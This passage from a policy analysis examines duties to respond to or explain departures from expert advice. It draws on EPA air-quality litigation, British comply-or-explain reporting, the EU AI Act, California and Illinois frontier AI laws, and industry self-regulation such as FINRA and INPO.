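The acceptance rate also depends on which recommendations the advisers decide not to make. Suppose an AI advisory body has a hundred possible recommendations, forty easy and sixty hard. The agency would accept 90% of the easy ones with or without a duty to respond. It would accept 10% of the hard ones if it owed no reply and 20% if it had to give reasons, so in this example the duty does raise acceptance of the hard recommendations.

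| Situation | Easy ones sent | Hard ones sent | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, advisers send everything | 40 | 60 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 42% |
| Duty, advisers send everything | 40 | 60 | 36 + 12 = 48 | 48% |
| Duty, advisers hold back most hard ones | 40 | 10 | 36 + 2 = 38 | 76% |

If the advisers send all their recommendations, the duty doubles the number of hard recommendations the agency accepts but raises the overall acceptance rate by only six percentage points. If the published replies make the advisers cautious, the rate rises to 76%, but the agency accepts fewer hard recommendations than it did without the duty. The acceptance rate is therefore a misleading measure of the system, because it is highest in the worst of the three outcomes.

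How cautious advisers become probably depends on who appoints them. The President nominates the NTSB's members and the Senate confirms them, so they don't need the Secretary of Transportation's goodwill to keep their seats. They have repeated requests that the FAA refused. The SEC appoints most of its own committee, but that committee still adopted its AI recommendation hours after the chairman dismissed it. The committee had less chance than usual of persuading the SEC, because the SEC had already withdrawn its earlier proposals for AI-related rules. So a duty to respond does not always make advisers cautious, even when the body that must respond appoints them.

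A public body may also accept a recommendation and never adopt it. Under Section 1135, the Secretary must say whether the Secretary intends "to carry out procedures" to adopt a recommendation. The Secretary can therefore accept one by promising to start writing a rule, and that work may take years or stop. Similarly, a national regulator can tell a European authority that it intends to comply and then not do so.

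The climate committee directly measures how far the government's actions fall short of its promises. In its 2021 report to Parliament, the committee reviewed the 92 policy recommendations it had made a year earlier and found some progress on 72, but the government had fully carried out only 11, or about one in eight. The government adopted the committee's figure for the sixth carbon budget that same year, so the committee looks far more successful when judged by the headline target than by finished policies.

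Counts of finished work are also hard to interpret because they depend on when the work began. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) reported an unusually productive year. This is weak evidence that the new yearly report on airline safety had an effect. The report became law in August 2010, so the law was in force for only five months of that year, and the department must have started much of the work earlier.

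### Comparisons that could separate the effects

The 2010 law could still support a better test. It required yearly reports on airline recommendations but not on railway or road recommendations, although the same Secretary answers all of them. A researcher could compare the share of each kind that the department completed before and after the change. Suppose the share completed within five years rose from 50% to 65% for airlines, and from 50% to 60% for railways and roads. Something that affected the whole department would then probably explain ten points of the airline increase, and the reporting duty would explain the other five.

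Even those five would be open to doubt. Congress passed the law after a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed fifty people. The crash itself put pressure on airline regulators, and that pressure could have produced the same improvement without any new report.

Another test would compare one recipient's replies with and without the duty. Section 1135 stopped applying to the US Coast Guard in 2003, when it moved from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security. Congress later gave it a similar duty. If the duty matters, the Coast Guard's replies to the NTSB should have become slower or vaguer while it had no such duty. The move changed much else about the Coast Guard, but the NTSB still advised it on many of the same subjects.

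Either study would have to account for advisers being cautious about what they recommend. Independent engineers could rate how costly and difficult each recommendation was, without knowing whether the authority had accepted it. The researcher would then compare recommendations of equal difficulty and check whether difficult ones became rarer once the duty began. The advisers' abandoned drafts would also help, if they were kept.

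A new AI advisory body could test more reliably whether a duty to respond changes what an agency does. After the body submitted its recommendations for the year, an official would draw lots to decide which half the agency had to answer with reasons. The agency could treat the other half as it liked. Since the advisers would not know which recommendations would be drawn, they could not make those easier to carry out. After two or three years, outsiders could compare what the agency had done about each half.

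The experiment would miss any general caution that the duty caused, because that caution would affect both halves equally. Members whose recommendations were not drawn for a response would also complain, with some justification, that their advice deserved an answer as much as anybody's. An agency that currently owes no replies could say that answering half the recommendations would still give members more than they get now.

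## What happens when courts enforce the duty to explain

The NTSB can publish a weak reply from the Secretary of Transportation, but it cannot make the Secretary write a better one. American air-quality law lets courts require better reasons from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits pollutants such as soot and ozone after hearing from a committee of scientists. If the EPA departs from the committee's advice without adequate reasons, a state or a health charity can ask a court to send the decision back to the agency.

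### The committee and the duty

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977. The EPA Administrator appoints its seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air-pollution agency. EPA has often added a panel of specialists on the pollutant under review. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), former members stress that the committee exists to give scientific opinions, not to represent stakeholders. The committee's record is therefore evidence about the duty to explain, but not about balanced membership.

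The Clean Air Act requires health limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA must review each limit every five years, and an advisory committee recommends changes. If a proposed rule differs from the committee's advice "in any important respect", EPA must give its reasons in both the proposal and the final rule.

Challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges decide whether EPA considered the evidence and explained its choice rationally, but they do not pick a limit themselves. The record they read includes the committee's advice.

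### Fine particles: a reason that was only a preference

In 2006 EPA reviewed its limit on the yearly average of fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel. The committee advised lowering the limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to between 13 and 14, but EPA left it unchanged.

EPA based the yearly limit only on studies of people who had breathed the particles for years. It said studies of short exposures should be used to set a separate daily limit, which it cut from 65 to 35. But the committee had relied on three short-exposure studies because they found harm in places where the yearly average was already below 15.

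In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit took EPA's reasons one at a time:

1. EPA said its approach was consistent with the committee's advice. The judges disagreed, because the committee had objected directly to keeping 15.
2. EPA accepted the committee's account of the short-exposure studies but thought it "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. The judges found that this did not explain why. EPA had itself used such studies for the yearly limit in 1997.
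3. EPA expected that cutting pollution on the worst days would also cut it on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But the fall in those cities had probably followed controls on other pollutants, and a city that already met the daily limit would not have to do anything.
4. EPA discounted two studies that linked the particles to weaker lungs in children. The judges thought it had done so too hastily.

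EPA won on other points. The committee had considered a risk assessment reliable, and on one assumption it predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under EPA's limits. A yearly limit of 12 might have prevented up to 80% of them. EPA had explained its doubts about the assessment's methods, and the judges accepted them. The agency could therefore overrule its advisers when it gave specific reasons, but it lost when it only stated a preference. An AI agency that rejected its advisers' recommendation merely as "disproportionate" would probably lose for the same reason.

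In this case, the advisers also exposed a bad reason, as they should according to the theory. EPA had set a separate limit to protect visibility at the same level as its health limit. It defended this by noting that 27% of counties would probably fail the health limit, compared with 24% for one version of the visibility limit the committee wanted. The committee had already told EPA that the similarity was "a numerical coincidence". The judges agreed, and pointed out that between 47% and 85% of counties would fail six other versions within the committee's range.

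The court considered only what was on record when EPA decided. It ignored an argument EPA's lawyers first made in their brief and a letter the committee sent just after the Administrator signed the rule.

EPA had to reconsider the yearly limit, but the limit of 15 stayed in force in the meantime because striking it down would have left people with less protection. In December 2012, six years after the original decision, EPA lowered the limit to 12 after a new review, within the range of 11 to 13 that the committee by then supported. The penalty for bad reasons is therefore milder than it looks, because an authority that wants a weak standard can lose in court and still keep it for years.

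### Ozone: advice that mixed science and policy

EPA's 2008 limit on ozone led to a different result. A panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended lowering the limit from 80 parts per billion to between 60 and 70, but EPA chose 75.

EPA argued that the evidence of harm was strong at 80 but became uncertain at lower levels. One important series of experiments had tested groups of thirty people at 80 and at 60, but at no level in between. At 60, no more than six people lost a tenth or more of their lung function. One of the advisers had called the number of data points "pitiful". EPA added that the panel's recommendation mixed science with policy, and that the policy choice belonged to the Administrator.

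In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit described two ways EPA can reject the committee's advice. EPA can dispute the science, but it must then give a sound scientific reason, which the judges will examine closely. Or it can accept the science and explain why it tolerates a different level of risk, and the judges will mostly defer.

EPA had made no specific scientific finding about 70. The court said EPA's general remarks about uncertainty would have been unacceptable if the committee had concluded that harm was likely at that level. But the committee had never made clear whether it chose 70 because it expected harm there or because it wanted a wider margin of safety. The judges therefore treated the disagreement as a policy matter and upheld 75. Lazarus (2013), a Harvard law professor, said this distinction decided the case. He saw nothing in the ruling to suggest that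 the court would have rejected a limit of 70.

EPA did lose on a second ozone limit, meant to protect plants, where it had again compared its own choice with a convenient alternative.

When courts enforce the duty to explain, advisers therefore have to make their advice clearer too. The committee, known as CASAC, did this in 2014, when it said that the evidence supported a health limit between 60 and 70 and then gave separate "policy advice" to go below 70. EPA chose exactly 70 the next year, and the court upheld that limit in 2019. Because CASAC had separated the two, EPA could see which part of the advice it could reject most safely. In a later CASAC draft (2023), all members but one backed 55 to 60 and called this a "scientific judgement", which EPA would have found harder to dismiss as a matter of policy.

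### Choosing different advisers

EPA has nothing to explain if its advisers recommend what it already wants, and the Administrator chooses the advisers.

In October 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists with EPA grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said the grants compromised their independence, but he did not bar scientists funded by industry. A federal judge in New York ruled against the policy in February 2020, and the D.C. Circuit did the same in April in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. Both courts faulted EPA for not properly explaining its break with a long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. EPA dropped the policy, but a committee formed while it was in force had already advised on fine particles and ozone.

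In October 2018 the EPA also disbanded its specialist panel on particles. A year later, twenty former panel members met without the agency's support and published their own advice.

| Year of advice | Who advised on fine particles | Yearly limit advised | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The committee | 13–14 | Kept 15 |
| 2019 | The committee, with members chosen under President Trump | Divided over keeping 12 | Kept 12 in 2020 |
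| 2019 | Former specialist panel | 8–10 | Owed no reply |
| 2022 | The committee, with members chosen under President Biden | 8–10 (majority) or 10–11 (minority) | Chose 9 in 2024 |

New studies published between 2019 and 2022 cannot explain the whole change in the committee's advice, because the former panel had already recommended 8 to 10 in 2019. The committee's membership probably mattered too. Still, handpicked advisers do not always agree with the agency. In February 2020 the committee recommended no change to the ozone limit, as EPA wanted, but it also urged the agency to restore the specialist ozone panel, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

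President Biden's EPA Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in 2021. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that two of the dismissed members returned. The chair, Tony Cox, did not, although EPA (2020) had given him a new three-year term months earlier. The National Association of Scholars, which has ties to Cox, says in *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* that a similar dismissal from EPA's Science Advisory Board that year was of "dubious legality".

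The second Trump administration dismissed the committee again within days of taking office in January 2025, according to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*. The administration said it wanted EPA to reverse the "politicization" of the advisory boards under President Biden. The seats stayed empty until March 2026, when EPA appointed seven members, with Cox as chair again, according to its *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026). Two work for industrial companies, two for state agencies and two for consultancies, and none lists a university affiliation.

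The seventh is an ophthalmologist, who fills the physician's seat. For fifty years that seat had gone to lung and heart specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution (Joselow 2026, *Eye Doctor Named Air Pollution Advisory Board Draws Pushback*). The appointment meets the wording of the law, which requires a physician but doesn't specify a field. In July some of the dismissed advisers formed a rival group under two non-profits (Borst 2026, *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*), but EPA does not have to respond to it.

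Even with new advisers, EPA still faces some constraint from the courts. In November 2025 the agency asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 limit of 9 on fine particles, which would have spared it a new rulemaking. The court upheld the limit on 26 June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). If EPA now wants a looser limit, it will have to propose one and defend it. If the new committee recommended going back to 12, EPA would not have to explain a departure from its advice, but it would still have to explain why it no longer accepted its 2024 conclusions. Judges also give weight to the views of the agency's career staff, as Legal Planet noted after an earlier fine-particle ruling (*The importance of outside advisors and career staff*, 2009).

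The law firm Foley Hoag suggests in *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) that repeated purges may lead courts to trust the committee less. The firm also recalls an earlier claim that following the committee's advice is both necessary and sufficient for a rule to survive in court. "Necessary" is too strong, since the ozone limit of 75 survived without following that advice. But if following the advice is close to sufficient, each administration has a good reason to replace the last one's advisers.

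### Delay and defensive writing

Court review is slow, though judges cause only part of the delay. The ozone case took five years and two months from the first petition to the decision. It was on hold for nearly half of that time while EPA reconsidered the limit and then abandoned the attempt, according to dates in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ozone NAAQS Litigation Group et al. v. EPA* (2013). The advisers can also be slow. In 2022 they paused their review of EPA's ozone policy plans to study the science more closely, Bloomberg Law reported in *Clean Air Panel Takes ‘Unprecedented’ Pause for Science Review* (2022).

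Lawsuits sometimes speed up an agency. EPA began its review of the particle limits in 1997 and missed the five-year deadline. It published a proposal in January 2006 only because environmental groups had sued and obtained a court-approved timetable.

Defensive writing is harder to measure. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to answer every serious objection in advance, since its lawyers cannot add reasons later. Some of this work improves the decision, and some only protects the agency. Because judges examine policy less closely, the ozone ruling also gives officials a reason to describe a scientific disagreement as a policy judgement, which would make the published reasons less honest.

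Scholars have argued for decades about whether court review "ossifies" rulemaking, making it so laborious that agencies avoid it. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst made an influential case that it does, describing how the US car-safety regulator turned from writing standards to ordering recalls after defeats in court. Jason and Susan Yackee tested the idea on rules the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990, and in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) they found little sign of serious or widespread delay. This is good evidence that agencies can still finish rules, but weaker evidence against Mashaw and Harfst, because a count of finished rules omits those an agency was deterred from starting. An AI regulator could retreat in a similar way by relying on informal guidance and private talks with developers, which courts would find much harder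 to review.

### What an AI version would need

Judges could review the soot and ozone limits because the advice contained a number. Suppose an AI advisory body recommends blocking any model that raises amateurs' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to more than 10%, and the agency sets the threshold at 20%. A court could ask whether the agency doubts the measurements or accepts more risk. If the advisers had only asked for "low" risk, the agency could claim to agree with them. The ozone ruling also gives advisers good reason to say which parts of their advice are findings and which are views about acceptable risk.

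The agency would have to put the advice, the evidence and its reasons on a public record by the time it made its decision. A challenger would also need standing, the legal right to sue. In American federal courts that usually means showing a concrete injury, which people who breathe polluted air can often do. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The estimated risk to each member was tiny, but the group had nearly half a million members, and two to four of them would probably develop skin cancer as a result. This reasoning fits the risk of an AI catastrophe badly, because the most likely outcome is that nobody is hurt and the alternative is that a great many people are.

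| AI standard | Testable advice the authority must answer | Public record | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | None | Drafts and minutes closed | Campaign groups, rarely |
| EU code of practice | None | Three drafts, with partial reasons | Campaign groups, rarely |
| NIST's voluntary framework | None | No published records from its AI consortium | Probably nobody, as it binds nobody |
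| Joint Commitment | None | No duty to publish audits | Nobody on the ground of unanswered advice |
| California's criteria for IVOs | None yet | Working groups' findings go to the Legislature | Any interested person, if the criteria are regulations |

In the EU, a private party that challenges a general measure must usually show that it is directly and individually concerned, and campaign groups seldom can. The Scientific Panel's reasoned alerts about dangerous models come closest to the kind of advice a court could use. But the AI Office does not have to explain why it closes an alert, and no rule requires the Panel's or the Office's reasoning to be made public.

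California has the best chance of meeting all three conditions. If its criteria count as regulations, the agency will have to answer public comments on them, and any interested person can ask a court to rule on their validity. Suppose a comment proposed that no assessor earn more than a tenth of its income from one developer. The agency would have to adopt the limit or give reasons for refusing that a judge could read.

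## Comply-or-explain duties placed on AI companies

A court can send the EPA's reasons back and ask for better ones. When a company has a comply-or-explain duty, investors or regulators usually judge its reasons, and several AI laws now rely on them to do so. British company law has the longest record of such a duty.

### How British companies explain themselves

In 1992 Sir Adrian Cadbury's committee published a code of good practice for company boards. Listed companies could depart from any part of it if they said so and gave reasons. The Combined Code built on Cadbury's code in 1998, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) now maintains a successor, the UK Corporate Governance Code. According to Flockhart's *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, the UK Listing Rules require a company to disclose any provision it does not follow and explain why. The Combined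 Code left it to "shareholders and others" to judge companies' reasons.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied how comply-or-explain worked at 245 large non-financial companies between December 1998 and June 2004. For each company and year, they recorded whether the company complied with each of eight provisions and, if not, what it said. One provision was that at least a third of the board should be non-executive directors, who do not help to manage the company. Companies complied in 84.7% of 10,288 cases, and the rate rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period.

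The explanations were much weaker. Companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures from the code, although it required one. About six in ten departures had an explanation that could have come from almost any company, and about two in ten had one that mentioned circumstances a reader could check. The later journal article, *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), also reports that companies often used standard explanations.

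Reuters, for example, told shareholders in 1999 that it considered a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline gave a better explanation in 2002 for offering its executives longer contracts than the code advised. It said the contracts stopped executives from joining competitors with the company's secrets, and that it had compared them with contracts at similar companies. Arcot and colleagues judged only whether such reasons were specific, not whether they were right, so two in ten is a generous count of good explanations.

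Shareholders were supposed to demand better explanations from companies that did not comply, but most of these companies repeated the same explanation every year until they began to comply. This suggests that any pressure was for compliance. The supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors and gave little explanation. Its shareholders apparently accepted this until July 2004, when it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. It appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

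Investors may have missed out on higher returns by not reading companies' explanations. Shares in companies that either complied fully or gave specific reasons for not complying returned about five percentage points a year more than shares in companies that gave vague reasons or none. The gap was more than twelve points after adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. If many investors had traded on the explanations, they would have bid up the better companies' prices and narrowed the gap. The calculation did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so some of the gap may have been unrelated to governance.

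### The FRC's recent reviews

Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of 100 companies. The number that disclosed a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). Some of the fall occurred because more companies actually complied. For instance, many companies once departed from a provision on executives' pensions, but by 2025 only three still reported doing so.

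However, the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) says that several companies claimed full compliance while clearly departing from a provision. The FRC blames a culture in which companies, investors and their advisers treat departures with suspicion, which leads companies to declare full compliance and write boilerplate.

In the FRC's latest review, published in November 2026, the number of companies disclosing a departure rose to 39. Nearly all of them named the provision, but the FRC still thought the explanations could be better, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026). *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places*, by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, found that 29% of the companies that departed from the code in 2025 went beyond a minimal explanation, the same share as in 2024. The firm's scale differs from the one Arcot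 and colleagues used, but two decades of guidance do not seem to have improved explanations much.

The FRC's guidance describes what a good explanation contains. It should

- set out the background
- give a convincing reason for the alternative
- describe any risks and what the company is doing about them
- say whether and when the company will comply
- be clear and persuasive.

An explanation of why a company skipped a safety test could be held to the same list.

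### The EU: sign the code or show another way

The EU's AI Act contains two comply-or-explain duties. The first covers common specifications, the Commission's own substitute for harmonised standards. Under Article 41, a provider that does not follow them must "duly justify" that its own technical solution meets the Act's requirements to at least an equivalent level. The second covers the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may decline to sign. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

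Both duties are stricter than the British one. A British company need only say that a provision does not suit it, but an AI provider has to show that it meets the law's requirements in another way. Suppose a specification required a provider to test a system on 5,000 cases, and the provider used 2,000 harder ones. It would need evidence that its smaller test found at least as many faults, not just an argument that 5,000 cases were excessive.

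Companies that sign must also justify the tests and safeguards they choose. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that leaving this choice to companies could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI can therefore rely on the code to show how it manages severe risks, but it must find another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta must find another way to show that it meets every duty that applies to its models.

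Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for explanations on 24 August, according to Fladgate and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

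One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Those companies had to supply the summary and describe how they comply with copyright law. If a reply is inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model.

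The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests, and neither Article 41 nor the duty to show alternative means requires a company to publish its justification. An outside researcher who wants to know how Meta justifies its approach therefore has to rely on what Meta or the Commission chooses to disclose, whereas a British shareholder can read a company's explanation even when it is poor.

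### California: explain, but against no named standard

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, without prescribing any particular standard.

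This lacks the "comply" half of comply or explain. When a British company departs from a numbered provision, a reader can look up what it should have done, but there is no such provision to check a Californian developer against. The developer could write that it takes relevant standards into account where appropriate, and the quoted wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

To give a much more useful explanation, a developer could name a standard and say that it follows everything except the part on outside testing before internal use, because the two qualified testers it approached had no free staff until June. The developer could add that its own employees are doing the tests until then, that they could miss something an outsider would notice, and that the model has no internet access in the meantime. That explanation would satisfy all of the FRC's points.

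But SB 53 gives the developer a reason to prefer the vague version, which promises almost nothing. The law requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it has done so. The useful version contains promises about a date, staff testing and internet access, and the state could penalise the developer for breaking any of them. A British company takes a smaller risk by being specific, because the code does not bind it to its explanation.

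SB 53 comes closer to comply or explain when a developer changes its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it drops a promise to test whether every model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, readers can compare the two versions and see what the justification has to explain. Developers must also describe and justify their redactions, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

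Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state still had no audit requirement for AI. SB 813, signed that September, left the use of assessors voluntary.

### Illinois: the auditor explains

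Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Large developers must file yearly disclosure statements with the state from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year, so no audit report under the law exists yet. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

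The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to cover the same topics as in California, including the developer's approach to standards, and it also names no standard. Unlike in California, it is the auditor who reports departures, in a report that must describe any "material deviations" from the Act's requirements for frameworks and give "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". Those requirements include complying with the framework itself, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework also deviates from the law.

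Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before every release, an outside party will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and in March 2028 the developer skips a test to launch a week earlier. The auditor would have to report this and state the reason, even if the developer would rather not disclose it. This could catch the kind of undisclosed departure that the FRC keeps finding in Britain, but the public might wait a long time to learn of it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but an auditor that started in November might not deliver the report until the new year.

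If the framework had promised outside tests only "where appropriate", the auditor might have had no deviation to report, though a strict auditor could object that the phrase does not describe an approach. The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, as it can under California's SB 813.

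The trade association TechNet objected that, without national standards, auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran a test it had promised, but whether the company should have promised more is a matter of judgement unless somebody has written a standard. TechNet used this to argue against requiring audits, but it is an equally good argument for naming a standard.

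| Duty | What the company departs from | Who explains | Who sees the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Corporate Governance Code | A numbered provision | The company | Anyone |
| AI Act, common specifications | The Commission's technical rules | The company | Authorities |
| AI Act, code of practice | A code it has not signed | The company | The Commission |
| SB 53 | Its own earlier framework | The company | Anyone, with redactions |
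| SB 315 | The law and its own framework | The auditor, and the company for changes | Anyone, with redactions |

### Who could punish a bad explanation

Critics of comply or explain expect companies to write boilerplate wherever no informed reader can punish them for it. The British evidence strengthens this objection, because British shareholders paid little attention to explanations even though they vote on directors and the code exists largely to protect them.

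OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have more shareholders, as Fladgate reported in September that both were preparing to list on the stock market. Investors will probably oversee safety frameworks no better than they oversaw board structures, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares. If a company disclosed that it had skipped a test, some investors would be pleased that the product had come out on time.

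The AI Office is better placed to assess these explanations. It can demand the evidence behind them and test the model itself. Because it receives replies from many providers, it can notice when one company calls something impossible that another already does. It can also impose much larger penalties than California or Illinois. A developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million, while the maximum civil penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million in Illinois.

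It is uncertain whether the office will use these powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use them early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Penalizing American companies also carries political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation. A company that doubts the Commission will enforce the rules has less reason to write a careful explanation.

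People close to the models could also help expose false explanations. The Commission has opened a tool for whistleblowers, a tool for complaints, and a channel for firms that build products on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations, although lawmakers removed contractors from that protection. An employee could reveal, for example, that a promised test never took place, but could not contradict an explanation that makes no specific claims.

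Anthropic's proposed framework for a federal law would have an independent evaluator judge the developer's explanation itself. The evaluator would assess whether the developer's risk report gave enough information, how rigorous its analysis was and whether its redactions were justified, and would say whether it disagreed with the main claims. The Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so a developer could pass that audit with a thin explanation and still get a poor review from the evaluator Anthropic proposes.

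Comply-or-explain duties are easier to monitor in AI than in company law. The Illinois law probably covers only a handful of developers, so a small team of researchers could read every framework closely each year, which no investor could do for every listed company. Journalists and rival laboratories will read them too. Public criticism of a vague explanation probably worries a well-known AI company more than it would worry a little-known manufacturer.

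Arcot and colleagues suggest a way to decide when the choice between complying and explaining is worth keeping. They divide the number of specific explanations for departing from a provision by the number of departures with no explanation. For the rule that a third of the board should be non-executive, unexplained departures outnumbered specific explanations and 98% of companies already complied, so Arcot and colleagues thought little would be lost by making the rule compulsory. Specific explanations were much more common for the provision on having a senior independent director, which suggests that some companies had real reasons to do without one.

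A regulator could apply the same test to the EU's code of practice. Suppose ten providers depart from its measure on outside evaluators, and six give specific reasons while one gives none. The option to explain instead of complying is then worth keeping. If ten depart from the measure on reporting incidents, and one gives specific reasons while six give none, the EU should consider making that measure compulsory in the same form for everyone. With so few companies, two or three could change the result, so the regulator would need to read the reasons as well as count them. The AI Office could publish the counts without revealing any company's secrets. California and Illinois could not produce such counts, because their laws name no standard to count departures from.

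## Whether industry-led bodies hold their members to standards

Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic based their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a member or put it out of business, but the chemical industry's best-known safety programme expelled no members in its first decade. Industry funds and largely runs both, so its funding and control cannot explain why only FINRA punishes its members.

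### FINRA and the law behind it

By law, a brokerage firm that deals with the American public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts the firm out of business. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which normally publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

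FINRA does use its powers. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, the largest penalty it had imposed until then. But FINRA has also missed serious fraud. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that its examiners had overlooked repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who was selling investors worthless certificates of deposit.

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires more public governors than industry governors. The board currently has eleven public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive, so public governors make up only half of it. If the chief executive sided with the industry governors, a vote would end in an 11–11 tie. The chair comes from a brokerage, and one of the industry governors is Robinhood's chief legal officer.

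A public governor on FINRA's board cannot have a "material business relationship" with a broker, but may have spent a career working for one. Stoltmann and Edwards object in *FINRA Governance Review* that many have. They wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so they had an interest in a tougher FINRA. But their main example is hard to dismiss. William Heyman, then the chair, first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor later reclassified him as "non-industry" and then as "public", although he had not changed employer.

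FINRA's board appoints its public governors from names put forward by its own nominating committee. Massachusetts proposed in 2007 that investor groups choose them instead. Of the eleven now serving, one works for a teachers' pension fund, and FINRA lists none with a post at a consumer or investor advocacy group. The board also meets in private, as InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* reported.

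The SEC could press FINRA on all this but has seldom tried. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the SEC had conducted little or no oversight of FINRA's governance.

Legal powers did not prevent the industry's worst collective failure either. Dealers were keeping the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, and FINRA's predecessor had known the facts for some time but had done nothing to protect the public. Academics uncovered the practice in the 1990s, which they could do only because share prices were published.

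### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and described a demanding system, even though most of INPO's directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects.

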